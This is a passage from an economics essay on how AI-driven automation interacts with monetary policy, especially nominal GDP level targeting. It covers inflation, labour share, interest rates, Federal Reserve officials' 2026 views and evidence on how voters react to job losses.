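| Unemployment in the AI sector if total spending stays on its path, percent | 1.8 | 4.2 |
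| Unemployment in the whole economy if total spending stays on its path, percent | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Rate cut needed for full employment, percentage points | 1.48 | 3.34 |
| Extra total spending at full employment, percent | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Price rise in the other sector at full employment, percent | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Price rise in the whole economy at full employment, percent | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The central bank can't send the extra spending only to the sector with idle workers. Seventy cents of each additional dollar goes to the other sector, where everybody already has a job and firms can't produce more, so its prices rise by the full 3.3 percent in the automation case. With either kind of AI, reducing unemployment by one percentage point adds just under 2 points of inflation. Automation is worse because it puts more people out of work to begin with.

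A standard Taylor rule, the usual alternative, would not do much better in this model. The central bank would cut its rate by only about 0.4 points in either case, leaving most of the unemployment in place. Supporters of nominal GDP targeting can fairly say that it performs almost as well here as ordinary policy, but not that it prevents the job losses.

The model may overstate the problem by limiting workers' movement between sectors. If workers could move freely, the rate cut needed after automation would shrink from 3.34 points to 1.05, and after augmentation from 1.48 to 0.44. But letting machines move would raise the cut needed after automation to 4.09 points, because machines would leave the unaffected sector and raise its costs. The model is also optimistic in letting wages and prices adjust freely after the first year.

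Brault and colleagues argue that extra stimulus could do harm in the long run because automation permanently reduces the number of people the AI sector can usefully employ, and a central bank that keeps workers there may delay their move to other work. This is the best argument for accepting the unemployment that remains under a nominal GDP target. It is weakest for people who can't do the other jobs available, which was Gwern's objection to Yudkowsky in 2013.

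If AI mainly augments workers and spreads to most of the economy, the inflation figures won't show the problem either. When the AI sector accounts for 70 percent of spending, its falling prices offset rising prices elsewhere, and the central bank can have full employment with inflation at about zero. The two sectors are still diverging, but the overall price index doesn't show it. Neither does total spending, which can stay on target however jobs are distributed.

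### Automation that raises prices

In both Fornaro and Wolf's model and the Bank of Canada's, automation at first raises prices if the central bank tries to keep everybody employed. Most people who discuss AI and inflation assume instead that higher productivity will lower prices, and the case for letting prices fall under a nominal GDP target depends on the same assumption.

Rearranging the wage-bill identity shows why:

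real wage = labour share × output per worker

In the first year of Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, the labour share falls 2.5 percent, but output per worker rises only about 0.4 percent, because firms have not yet built most of the machines. The real wage has to be about 2.2 percent lower at full employment. Money wages don't fall while everybody has a job, so prices have to rise. Later, as firms add machines, productivity catches up and inflation drops slightly below its starting point.

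Fornaro and Wolf compare a central bank that maintains full employment with one that keeps the price level constant. Their equations also allow a comparison with one that keeps nominal GDP constant. Starting from a nominal GDP of 100, the three policies would produce these results in the first year.

| Policy | Nominal GDP | Rise in prices, percent | Jobs missing, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full employment | 102.6 | 2.2 | 0 |
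| Constant nominal GDP | 100 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Constant prices | 97.9 | 0 | 4.1 |

Compared with strict inflation targeting, the nominal GDP target saves almost half of the jobs. This advantage comes from the same feature that lets the central bank ignore a failed harvest. But few central banks target inflation as strictly as in the last row, and an ordinary flexible inflation target might produce a result close to the middle row.

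Whether prices rise, and for how long, depends on how much AI adds to productivity. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call machines that replace workers but make production only slightly cheaper, such as self-checkout tills, "so-so technologies". But if output per worker rose 6 percent in the year that the labour share fell 2.5 percent, real wages could rise more than 3 percent and full employment would not require higher inflation. The nominal GDP path would still limit total pay, but workers could accept smaller raises without becoming poorer.

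### Two Federal Reserve governors

Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) described three possible futures in the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* AI might spread gradually, as electricity and computers did, causing some temporary unemployment. It might advance so fast that it produced a "jobless boom" and made a large part of the population essentially unemployable. Or it might stall, which would endanger lenders rather than workers. Barr thought the evidence so far best fitted the gradual version.

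If AI permanently reduced demand for many kinds of work, he said, unemployment could be higher even in a healthy economy. Monetary policy can deal with a downturn, but not with a structural cause like this. He added that officials might find it hard to tell a downturn from structural change at the time, and that only some parts of the labour market might be changing structurally.

Cook (2026), in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, went further, warning that AI might force the Federal Reserve to choose between unemployment and inflation, as in the Bank of Canada model. She also said AI might displace workers before it creates new jobs, and thought education and workforce policy might suit the problem better because they can be aimed at the people affected.

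The identity helps somewhat with Barr's problem of telling the two kinds of unemployment apart. If jobs are disappearing and nominal GDP is below its target path, the economy is short of spending, and the central bank should ease. If nominal GDP is on its path while the labour share is falling, easing will help only by pushing up prices or by taking spending above the path. This test doesn't need an estimate of the unemployment rate in a healthy economy, which would be almost impossible to make while AI was changing that rate.

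The labour share is still a rough test. Statisticians publish it once a quarter and revise it. It can also fall for reasons unrelated to automation, such as an oil price rise or a lack of competition, so officials would have to judge for themselves why it was low.

### The American labour market in 2026

Unemployment fell from 4.3 percent when Cook spoke to 4.0 percent in November 2026. But Rainey reports that the November drop came from people leaving the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, although economists had expected them to add 90,000, and PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that revisions removed 78,000 jobs from the totals for the previous two months.

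Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want jobs already have them. That is a reasonable reading of 4.0 percent unemployment, which is far from mass unemployment. But people who stop looking for work aren't counted as unemployed, so the rate could stay low even if AI were pushing people out of the labour force. Retirement and lower immigration could also shrink the labour force, and the monthly figures can't separate these causes.

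AI was also creating some jobs. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturing add 13,000 jobs in November, and construction added 8,000. These jobs depend on the building boom continuing, and most are not the kind of work AI is best at replacing.

The clearest signs of trouble are among young people. Barr described a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, based on records from the payroll company ADP. It found that employment of early-career workers in highly exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had declined relative to that of other young workers and of experienced workers in the same jobs. The same researchers' August 2026 paper, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers.

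Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 Head Topics report. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

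Rigid wages would produce an employment gap between young workers in AI-exposed jobs and their peers, because firms that won't cut pay and don't want to fire people can reduce their wage bill by hiring fewer beginners. The gap does not measure how many jobs the whole economy has lost, since some of those who were not hired as programmers found other work. If firms are hiring fewer beginners for this reason, total employment could look healthy for years while it gets harder to start a career.

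The labour share was falling too. In the third quarter it was 53.0 percent of output in the nonfarm business sector, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Fornaro and Wolf's 60 percent covers a different part of the economy, so the rates of change are comparable but the levels aren't. The labour share fell 1.6 percent over the year (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026). That is less than half of the 3.5 percent threshold, but about three times the fall that would be enough to cost jobs if employers kept giving 3 percent raises on a 4 percent path. Nobody has shown how much of the decline AI caused.

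Nominal GDP grew about 6 percent over the same period, so total pay grew roughly 4.3 percent. If spending had grown 4 percent, with the same fall in the labour share, total pay would have grown only 2.3 percent. Hourly compensation, including benefits and bonuses, grew nearly 5 percent in the year to the third quarter, or 1 percent after inflation. If it had still grown nearly 5 percent, hours worked would have had to fall more than 2 percent.

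In practice the loss would probably have been smaller, because slower spending would have reduced inflation, and workers tend to accept smaller raises when inflation is lower. A smaller workforce would also need fewer hours of work. But the calculation shows that the tighter policy the rule called for in 2026 would have hurt workers, because the boom in spending had been offsetting a falling labour share, partly through inflation.

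### Targeting pay instead of spending

Since workers depend on the wage bill, a central bank could target that instead. Under a labour-income target, it would keep total pay growing 4 percent a year and let nominal GDP grow as fast as necessary. The identity then becomes simpler:

employment growth = labour income growth − wage growth

A falling labour share no longer causes job losses directly, because the central bank raises total spending to compensate. In the illustration with $100 of nominal GDP, total pay would reach $62.40 after one year whether or not the labour share fell, and wages could rise 3.5 percent with everyone employed. The drawback is inflation, and the table shows how much of it depends on productivity.

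| Labour share | Spending growth needed, percent a year | Inflation if output grows 2 percent | Inflation if output grows 6 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 60 percent | 4.0 | 2.0 | −1.9 |
| From 60 to 57 percent over three years | 5.8 | 3.7 | −0.2 |
| From 60 to 57 percent in one year | 9.5 | 7.3 | 3.3 |

Inflation wouldn't make the average worker richer. If output grows 2 percent and the labour share drops to 57 percent in one year, a labour-income target would mean wages rise 3.5 percent and prices rise 7.3 percent, so real wages fall about 3.6 percent. With a nominal GDP target and full employment, wages would fall 1.7 percent and prices would rise 2 percent, which reduces real wages by the same amount. But employers seldom cut wages, so a nominal GDP target would concentrate the loss on the people who lose their jobs, while a labour-income target would spread it over everybody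 who works.

Many people would prefer to share the loss, and for a gradual decline this would take a modest 3.7 percent inflation for three years. For a sudden decline, the central bank would have to explain why it was aiming for 7 percent inflation, and workers might demand bigger raises in response, which would eliminate the jobs that the policy was meant to protect. Pensioners with fixed incomes would lose, although automation had not affected their work. The rule also has no natural stopping point if machines keep taking over tasks. If the labour share went on falling 5 percent a year for a decade, with output still growing 2 percent a year, prices would double.

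A labour-income target would also have led to a different policy in 2026. Total pay grew about 4.3 percent, close to a 4 percent path, so the central bank would have had little reason to raise interest rates, although prices had risen 3.8 percent in the year to October. A nominal GDP target required much higher rates. Anyone who thinks the Federal Reserve should have prevented that inflation has a reason to reject the labour-income target, even though it would protect jobs better.

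The central bank could instead target money wages, the policy that Caratelli and Halperin tested. In their basic model this is the same as keeping spending steady, but with automation the two policies differ. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, where wages stay constant only at full employment, a strict wage target would require the central bank to raise nominal GDP to 102.6 in the first year and accept the 2.2 percent rise in prices.

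Wages are a poor signal of job losses because they barely fall when unemployment rises. In the same model, 2.3 percent of jobs could disappear while money wages fell by only about 0.2 percent, too little to distinguish from an error in the data. The average wage also depends on who still has a job. When American employers laid off millions of low-paid workers in April 2020, average hourly earnings jumped because the remaining workers were better paid. If AI mainly stops firms from hiring beginners, the average wage will rise for the same reason, and a central bank with a wage target would raise interest rates.

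## Interest rates, the lower bound and very fast growth

Whether a central bank targets spending, pay or wages, it works mainly through an interest rate, and automation changes the rate it needs to set. The textbook way to work out that rate starts with people deciding whether to spend a dollar now or save it for a year. Suppose that an extra dollar is worth half as much to people who already spend twice as much, an assumption that economists call logarithmic utility. People are then content with their level of saving when

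1 + i = (1/β) × (spending next year / spending this year)

This is the Bank of Canada model's equation without the assumption of a flat spending path. If β, the weight people give to next year, is 0.99 and spending grows 4 percent a year, the nominal interest rate i is about 5.1 percent. Ireland's estimate of the neutral rate is only 3 percent. The formula leaves out saving out of fear and the premium people pay for safe assets, so it is a better guide to changes in the rate than to its level.

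The condition contains only total spending, with no separate terms for output and prices. If output growth rises from 2 to 3 percent a year and the central bank stays on a 4 percent path, the interest rate stays at 5.1 percent. If the bank targets 2 percent inflation instead, spending grows 5 percent and the rate rises to 6.1 percent. So a lasting rise in productivity growth doesn't justify lower interest rates under either policy, although a central bank might cut them temporarily if prices fell faster than it expected.

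### The natural rate during automation

The natural rate is the real interest rate (the nominal rate minus expected inflation) at which the economy is at full employment. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, it rises during the investment boom and later falls below where it started. By their equations, it goes from 5.5 percent to a little over 6.5 in the first two years, takes about fourteen years to return to 5.5 and eventually settles near 4.7. They add that the early rise can disappear if firms find it costly to expand investment quickly, in which case the rate falls throughout. A long shortage of chips or electricity might have that effect.

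They also cite evidence from Cho and Williams (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, that the labour share and the natural rate are correlated, so a falling labour share would go with a falling natural rate, as in the model. But slower growth or weaker competition could affect both, so the correlation doesn't prove that one causes the other.

In *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) describes two opposing forces on the natural rate, drawing on unfinished work with the economist Mikael Juselius. AI investment pushes the rate up because firms want to borrow and build. Disruption in the labour market pushes it down because workers who normally spend most of their income start saving in case they lose their jobs. The strength of the second force depends on how much households have already saved. Fornaro and Wolf describe a different mechanism,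 in which workers save nothing and spend less only because they earn less. Both mechanisms would probably operate in practice, so the natural rate could start falling before wages do.

Investors also disagree about the net effect. A note on MacroMicro, an investment research site, argues that the productivity boom raises the neutral rate, and rejects the view that a falling labour share means a lower one.

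A nominal GDP target reduces the damage from misjudging the neutral interest rate only if it targets the level of spending. Suppose AI investment has raised the true neutral rate to 4 percent, while Ireland's formula still assumes 3. Spending growth and inflation then rise, and the formula's rate catches up with the true neutral rate only when spending is growing 6 percent a year, which is 2 points too fast. Spending keeps growing that fast for as long as the error lasts. Under a level target, the gap between spending and its path would widen every year, and the central bank would have to keep raising its rate until the gap closed.

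### Stuck at zero

A fall in the natural rate from 5.5 to 4.7 percent can be harmful because Fornaro and Wolf's 5.5 percent is the return on machines, and safe bonds earn much less. In a second version of the model, people value bonds because they are easy to sell, so bonds pay 5 points less than machines and start at 0.5 percent. Automation eventually makes the natural rate on bonds slightly negative, about −0.35 percent by their formulas. The central bank can't push its rate below zero, so the economy gets stuck at the lower bound. The table gives the long-run results that their formulas imply.

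| | Before automation | After, with no lower bound | After, with a bound at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real interest rate on bonds, percent | 0.5 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Output | 100 | 110 | 102 |
| Stock of machines | 100 | 123 | 112 |
| Jobs missing, percent | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A fall of a third of a percentage point in the natural rate is enough to wipe out most of the economy's gain from AI, partly because the economy starts with interest rates so close to zero. The American policy rate was well above zero in late 2026, so the natural rate would have to fall much further there to cause the same loss.

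The result also depends on Fornaro and Wolf's choice to put the bound on the real rate, which amounts to assuming no inflation. If prices rise 2 percent a year, a nominal rate of zero is a real rate of −2 percent, far below what this economy needs. A fixed spending path would help. The model has no growth once the machines are in place, so spending growth of 4 percent would all become inflation and the lowest possible real rate would be −4 percent. Inflation would be lowest during the boom, when the natural rate is high, and higher afterwards, when the natural rate is low. Selgin's productivity norm would not offer this protection, because it would keep spending flat once productivity stopped rising.

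If a sudden panic pushes interest rates to the lower bound anyway, the promise to return to the path raises spending right away, because the saving condition makes this year's spending proportional to the spending people expect next year. In the earlier example of a banking panic, people expected spending of 108 in year two under a level target and 105 under a growth-rate target. With interest rates at zero under both, spending today is about 3 percent higher under the level target, so the original shortfall is smaller. In his Mercatus Center interview with Halperin, Beckworth recalled that Michael Woodford and Gauti Eggertsson, two economists who studied policy at the lower bound, preferred a price-level target adjusted for the output gap. Woodford accepted a nominal GDP level target as a close and simpler substitute.

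People may doubt that the central bank would tolerate the extra inflation that catching up requires. By October 2026, American inflation had been above the Federal Reserve's goal for almost six years, and the Fed had already dropped the milder promise it made in 2020. Officials could also justify abandoning the old spending path by saying that AI had made its assumed growth rate obsolete, and then reset the path to the current level of spending. They might be right, so the public would find it hard to tell a correction from a broken promise.

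### Thirty percent growth

Some researchers expect AI to raise growth far beyond anything in economic history. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, define successful transformative AI as technology that makes world GDP grow more than 30 percent a year. They call this figure a rough approximation. It is about ten times the present growth rate, just as growth during the Industrial Revolution was about ten times faster than before.

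If spending stays on a 4 percent path while output grows 30 percent a year, prices fall 20 percent a year, because 1.04/1.30 is 0.8. Under the saving condition, the nominal interest rate depends only on spending growth, which is still 4 percent, so the rate stays at 5.1 percent. That is above the lower bound, even though cash gains a quarter in purchasing power every year. Savers still earn more from a bond than from cash, and the real interest rate is 31 percent. The table compares this with a 2 percent inflation target.

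| | 4 percent spending path | 2 percent inflation target |
|---|---|---|
| Spending growth, percent | 4 | 33 |
| Price change, percent | −20 | 2 |
| Nominal interest rate, percent | 5 | 34 |
| Real interest rate, percent | 31 | 31 |
| Market value of a ten-year, 5 percent bond issued at $100 | about $100 | about $19 |
| Lowest labour share after one year without wage cuts or lost jobs, percent | 58 | 45 |

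Keeping nominal GDP on a fixed path would protect banks from large losses on bonds and fixed-rate mortgages if growth took off. If the central bank instead stuck to its inflation target, nominal interest rates would soar, and banks holding old bonds or fixed-rate mortgages would be ruined despite the boom.

That result is fragile, though, because it depends on logarithmic utility. If people cared half as much about keeping their consumption even over time, the real rate would be only about 15 percent, and the nominal rate would have to be about −8 percent. If they cared twice as much, the nominal rate would be 37 percent. Fornaro and Wolf add a preference for wealth itself to the same condition, which lowers the rate further as rich people get richer. Korinek instead derives a high real rate from machines that can build machines, in which case the natural rate is a machine's annual output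 as a share of its value, minus depreciation. If a machine produced 40 percent of its value each year and lost 10 percent, the rate would be 30 percent.

If interest rates stay positive, people with average incomes could still pay their debts, because their money incomes would grow as they had expected. Borrowers whose sales can't keep up would struggle. If a furniture maker borrowed to buy machine tools, its output grows 2 percent a year, and its prices fall 20 percent a year along with everyone else's, its revenue is down by almost half after three years. Its loan payments haven't changed, and its lender can't recover much by seizing the tools, because their price has collapsed too. The damage would vary by industry. Korinek expects work that depends on a human touch to become the bottleneck, so a nursing home might keep its prices while the price of manufactured goods fell by more than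 20 percent a year.

The last row of the table uses the previous section's example, and wages have the same problem here. On the fixed path the labour share can still fall only from 60 to 58 percent in the first year, and an AI that could produce 30 percent growth would probably push it down much faster. A worker who took a 10 percent pay cut could still buy 12.5 percent more than the year before, so it would be absurd to lose a job rather than accept the cut. People might get used to pay cuts when prices were visibly collapsing, but nobody has experience of such an economy.

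These troubles come from keeping a spending path built on 2 percent real growth and 2 percent inflation. If real growth rose to 30 percent, it would make sense to raise the path, but moving straight to 33 percent spending growth would wipe out bondholders, while a gradual increase would spread the losses. A central bank would do better to publish a formula for changing the path before it needed one. Halperin said in March 2026 that he hoped to finish a paper called "Optimal Monetary Policy for the Singularity" that summer.

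### What bond markets expect

If investors believed in growth like this, interest rates would already have risen. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. People who expect AI to kill everybody also have less reason to save, because they don't expect to live to spend the money. Chow and colleagues therefore argue that long-term real interest rates are a better signal of coming transformative AI than share prices, which expected growth might raise and expected extinction would lower.

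Their evidence comes partly from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so the yields measure the real rate directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates went with faster GDP growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. Those periods overlap, so there are fewer independent observations than appear in the charts. They also used professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries, and measured how real rates responded to patents that changed growth expectations. The link held in each case. None of this evidence includes growth near 30 percent.

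Halperin put the American 30-year real interest rate at 2.75 percent on 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within its historical range. He thought efforts to fight inflation had probably caused much of the rise since the pandemic, and he concluded that markets were not very confident that transformative growth would come soon.

That conclusion is right, but it leaves room for a substantial chance of such growth. Suppose output grows 2 percent a year for 20 years and 30 percent a year for the next ten. Under logarithmic utility with β at 0.99, investors who were certain of this would demand a 30-year real rate of nearly 12 percent. If they gave it one chance in five and otherwise expected 2 percent growth throughout, the rate would be about 3.7 percent, compared with 3.0 if they gave it no chance. That difference could easily go unnoticed among the other things that move interest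 rates. Even odds would produce a rate of only about 5 percent. Investors value a safe bond mainly for the futures in which they turn out relatively poor, so a possible boom raises the rate much less than a certain one.

### Cheap capital and asset bubbles

When spending falls below its path, the central bank has to make credit cheaper, which also makes machines cheaper relative to workers. Fornaro and Wolf's *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation* (2021) models how firms choose between the two. Only machines can do some tasks, only people can do others, and either can do the rest. Suppose a $100,000 machine wears out at 15 percent a year and the interest rate is 5.5 percent. The machine costs $20,500 a year, so a firm that can pay people $20,000 to do the same work will hire them. If the interest rate falls to 4.5 percent, the machine costs $19,500 a year and the firm buys it.

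In the short run, a rate cut in the model raises employment, as usual, because firms need time to install machines. If rates stay low for years, productivity rises and firms need fewer workers for the same sales. A central bank's rate cuts could therefore help to shrink the labour share even while spending stays on its target path.

Raising interest rates would not clearly help workers. The model can have two outcomes with full employment, one with high interest rates, little automation and low wages, and another with low interest rates, strong demand, more automation and high wages. Workers are better off in the second. Interest rates also probably affect the adoption of AI less than that of factory robots, because a firm that rents software by the month has little capital to finance, and the price of a given AI ability falls so fast that a one-point change in rates hardly matters.

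Asset bubbles are a more immediate danger. Connolly (2026), writing in *The International Economy*, describes an earlier episode in which the prospect of future supply raised demand by more than that supply would justify, and demand then fell just as the supply arrived. The Federal Reserve responded with low rates and asset purchases, which Connolly argues inflated the housing bubble behind the crisis of 2007–2009. Connolly sees a real risk that AI will lead to a repeat, but notes important differences. An article in *Fortune* (2026) notes that regulators poorly understand the size and risks of the borrowing behind the AI boom, but it also cautions against raising rates in response to every price pressure from the building boom.

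A nominal GDP target would have protected against one version of this mistake, cutting rates because productivity is about to rise. It gives the central bank no reason to cut until spending falls short. But it would not stop every bubble, because share prices can soar while total spending grows 4 percent a year. After a crash, the same rule would require the central bank to ease strongly, the step Connolly blames for the next bubble.

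### Warsh's argument

Before becoming Federal Reserve chairman, Kevin Warsh based much of his case for lower interest rates on an expected AI productivity boom, according to Kedia (2026) in *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform*. He reasoned that higher productivity lets the economy grow faster without inflation, so a central bank that waits to see the gains in the data will keep money too tight. A Washington Examiner opinion piece defended this view, arguing that tight money could prevent the investment that would expand the economy's capacity.

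Kedia replied that treating lower inflation as guaranteed could lead to premature rate cuts. Janet Yellen, a former Federal Reserve chair, and the economist Jared Bernstein wrote that AI was raising many prices for now, which made Warsh's case for cuts "a lot less convincing" (quoted in Semafor). Price increases have supported their argument. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that demand for chips and electronic components pushed up the cost of consumer electronics, and that smartphone prices rose in October 2026 at the fastest pace on record.

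Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, made a different objection, which would hold even if AI did lower inflation. Permanently faster productivity growth makes firms want to invest more, and their demand for funds raises interest rates. This is Korinek's first force, and it is consistent with the saving condition. Warsh's own account of AI also supports this. In the text of his November speech on the Federal Reserve website, he recalls the old idea of a global saving glut, in which capital would sit idle because there were too few good investments. If AI has ended that shortage, the natural rate should be higher than it was in the 2010s.

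James Galbraith doubts that the interest rate matters much either way. In *Kevin Warsh's Best Move Is to Do Nothing*, he argues that only larger strategic changes, outside the Fed's power, can rein in this inflation. That may be true of oil or chip prices, but it does not explain 6 percent growth in total spending.

Warsh has since moved some way towards his critics. In July he expected the building boom to "increase measured prices" over the next year (Blockworks, *AI could send interest rates higher*), but voted to leave rates alone. On 16 September the Fed raised its rate by a quarter point, the first increase in three years (Mueller 2026, *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*). At its latest meeting, on 28 October, it kept the target range at 3.75 to 4 percent by a vote of 10 to 2, with Cook and Hammack dissenting (Gioino 2026, *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*). Warsh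 said that productivity growth was strong and inflation too high (Warsh 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*).

On 16 November Warsh presented three "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" for AI (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). In one, workers and owners share the gains, growth stays above its long-run average and the economy remains close to full employment. In another, growth is just as strong, but automation raises unemployment above the level consistent with full employment (Inquisitr, 2026, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses*). In the last, the returns on AI disappoint, share prices fall and the economy slows. Rugaber points out that Warsh did not mention inflation in the speech.

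A nominal GDP level target would help most in the last scenario, where spending would fall below its path, and least in the scenario of strong growth and high unemployment, where spending might never leave that path.

### Measuring an AI economy

A nominal GDP target requires officials to measure spending, which is easier than measuring real GDP because spending is a sum of money. Suppose a customer pays $20 a month for an AI service that becomes ten times as capable. Statisticians have to decide how much real output has risen, anywhere from not at all to tenfold, and each answer implies a different inflation rate. The service adds $20 a month to nominal GDP in every case. A central bank would therefore need the right answer to meet an inflation target, but not to meet a nominal GDP target.

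Statisticians also value software that a company writes for its own use at its production cost. If AI cuts that cost by 90 percent, recorded investment falls by 90 percent even though the company has the same software. If the price index included the whole fall in cost, measured real output would be correct. If the index left out the fall, the figures would show a slump in real investment.

Nominal GDP has its own problem, because one total may cover two very different economies. "Measuring the AI Economy", a May 2026 working paper by Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, separates everything AI produces from the human economy, which includes the chips and energy sold to the AI side. If the AI economy grows much faster in money terms, a fixed path for the total leaves less room for the human economy. The table assumes, for illustration only, an AI economy that starts at 5 percent of nominal GDP and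 grows 50 percent a year.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, on a 4 percent path | 100.0 | 104.0 | 108.2 | 112.5 |
| AI economy | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.3 | 16.9 |
| Human economy | 95.0 | 96.5 | 96.9 | 95.6 |

By year three, spending in the economy where nearly everybody works is shrinking, although the central bank has hit its target every year. Beckworth mentioned in the Halperin interview that some people favour a narrower, "core" version of the target, perhaps covering only consumer spending. Excluding the AI economy from the target would follow the same logic and protect pay in the rest of the economy. Total spending would then grow faster than 4 percent, and the Fed would have to decide whether a hospital run largely by AI counts as part of the AI economy.

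## Whether steady spending prevents political backlash

The third claim in the argument is that a country whose central bank keeps nominal GDP on its path will avoid a political crisis over AI and jobs. Nobody can test this directly, because no central bank has adopted the rule and AI has not yet displaced workers on a large scale. But economists have measured how voters reacted to slumps, to job losses concentrated in particular places, and to inflation. Steady spending should help a great deal against slumps, but it does little for people whose own industry is shrinking, and it can mean more inflation when supply is weak.

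### Slumps and banking crises

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) compares the results of 827 parliamentary elections in 20 rich countries from 1870 to 2014 before and after banking crises. Its figures for extremist parties start in 1919. Far-right parties won about 6 percent of the vote on average in the five years before a crisis and about 10 percent in the five years after. Far-left parties did not gain significantly. Since the Second World War, governing parties have lost about 4 points after a crisis, and parliaments have gained about one party.

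Ordinary recessions had weaker effects. The table shows the percentage growth in the far-right vote share over the five years after a recession began, so growth of 30 percent would take a party from 10 percent of the vote to 13. The last row covers severe recessions without a banking crisis, in which income per head fell faster than in the average banking crisis.

| Growth in the far-right vote share after five years, percent | 1919–2014 | 1919–1938 | 1950–2014 |
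|---|---|---|---|
| Recession with a banking crisis | 33 | 38 | 36 |
| Ordinary recession | 8 | 22 | 9 |
| Severe recession without a banking crisis | 12 | 26 | 29 |

Funke and colleagues conclude that banking crises have different political effects from other recessions. Their comparison with ordinary recessions since 1950 is convincing. Their comparison with severe recessions is less so, because the estimated effect of severe recessions, 29 percent, is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or larger than that of a banking crisis. Between the wars, even ordinary recessions helped the far right.

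If ordinary recessions since 1950 have barely moved votes, a central bank gains little political calm by smoothing them out, and the political value of nominal GDP level targeting lies in preventing deep slumps. Sumner thinks a commitment to restore spending would have made the 2008 crisis much milder. But Funke and colleagues suggest that voters turn on governments after a banking crisis partly because the crash looks avoidable and the bank rescues are unpopular. Voters could still be angry about both even if the central bank quickly returned spending to its path.

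The effects fade, but slowly. The gain in far-right votes is no longer statistically significant after about eight years, or two American presidential terms, and most of the other measures are back to normal within ten.

### Unemployment in Europe

In *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism* (2017), Algan, Guriev and colleagues studied unemployment after the 2008 crisis in about 220 regions of 26 European countries, as they explain on ProMarket. Where unemployment rose by one percentage point more, anti-establishment parties gained 2 to 4 points more of the vote.

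A simple comparison of regions could mislead, because something else might have both cost jobs and changed votes. Algan and colleagues therefore predicted each region's rise in unemployment from construction's share of its economy before the crisis. Regions that had built the most during the boom lost the most jobs in the crash, for reasons that had little to do with their politics in 2012. The predicted rises in unemployment went with changes in votes. The economists admit that the method falls short of a true experiment, since construction regions may differ in other ways, but they found no sign that immigration or education explained the result.

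Changes in unemployment predicted votes, but its level did not. This suggests that a region where unemployment had been 12 percent for decades would be politically calmer than one where it had just risen from 4 to 8 percent. In Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the rise in local unemployment from 2007 to 2015 was also a strong predictor of the Leave vote, while the level in 2015 was not. These results favour a nominal GDP level target, because it commits the central bank to reversing a slump quickly. They are less reassuring about AI, because rapid automation would also be a sudden change.

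National totals can also hide regional trouble. British unemployment was 5 percent in 2016, lower than in 2007, but in the median region it was 2 points higher than before the crisis. A central bank that looked only at national spending and unemployment would have had little reason to expect a political backlash.

Unemployment also damaged trust. In surveys, people in the worst-hit regions lost trust in their national parliaments, the European Parliament and the courts, but not in the police. The economists add on VoxEU that trust in the United Nations did not fall either, which suggests that Europeans blamed the politicians they thought responsible. Older people lost more trust than younger people, although unemployment rose more among the young. So the loss of trust was not limited to people who had lost their jobs. If AI mainly makes it harder for young people to start a career, their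 parents may be the ones who change their votes.

Not everybody accepts that the economy was the main cause. Ronald Inglehart and Pippa Norris argued in 2016 that populism reflects a cultural reaction against progressive values. Algan and colleagues reply that distrust of institutions, which Inglehart and Norris treat as a separate cause of populism, itself increased where unemployment rose. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that unemployment was the only cause. German unemployment returned to its pre-crisis level soon after 2009, but the Alternative for Germany still did well in later elections.

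In the first year of Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, 2.3 percent of jobs disappeared under a constant nominal GDP target and 4.1 percent under a constant price level. If each point of unemployment shifts 2 to 4 points of the vote, as the estimates above suggest, anti-establishment parties would gain roughly 5 to 9 points in the first case and 8 to 16 in the second, so the nominal GDP rule would prevent a little less than half of the shift. In the Bank of Canada's model, where automation leaves 1.2 percent of the workforce unemployed when spending stays on its target path, the gain would be 2 to 5 points.

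The guess assumes that voters would react to automation as Europeans reacted to a collapse in construction. They might be angrier at a technology company than at a property crash, or they might accept machines as progress, so the guess could be too low or too high. It is still a reasonable first estimate, and it puts the remaining backlash well above zero.

### The Chinese import shock

The surge in Chinese imports after 2000 is the closest thing to a natural test of the third claim, because many Americans lost their jobs to it while total spending grew steadily. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010. American nominal GDP was about $10.25 trillion in 2000, according to the national accounts. On a path of 5 percent annual growth, it would have reached $14.4 trillion in 2007, and the actual figure was about $14.5 trillion. Spending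 fell below the path after the 2001 recession and caught up by about 2005, much as a level target would have required.

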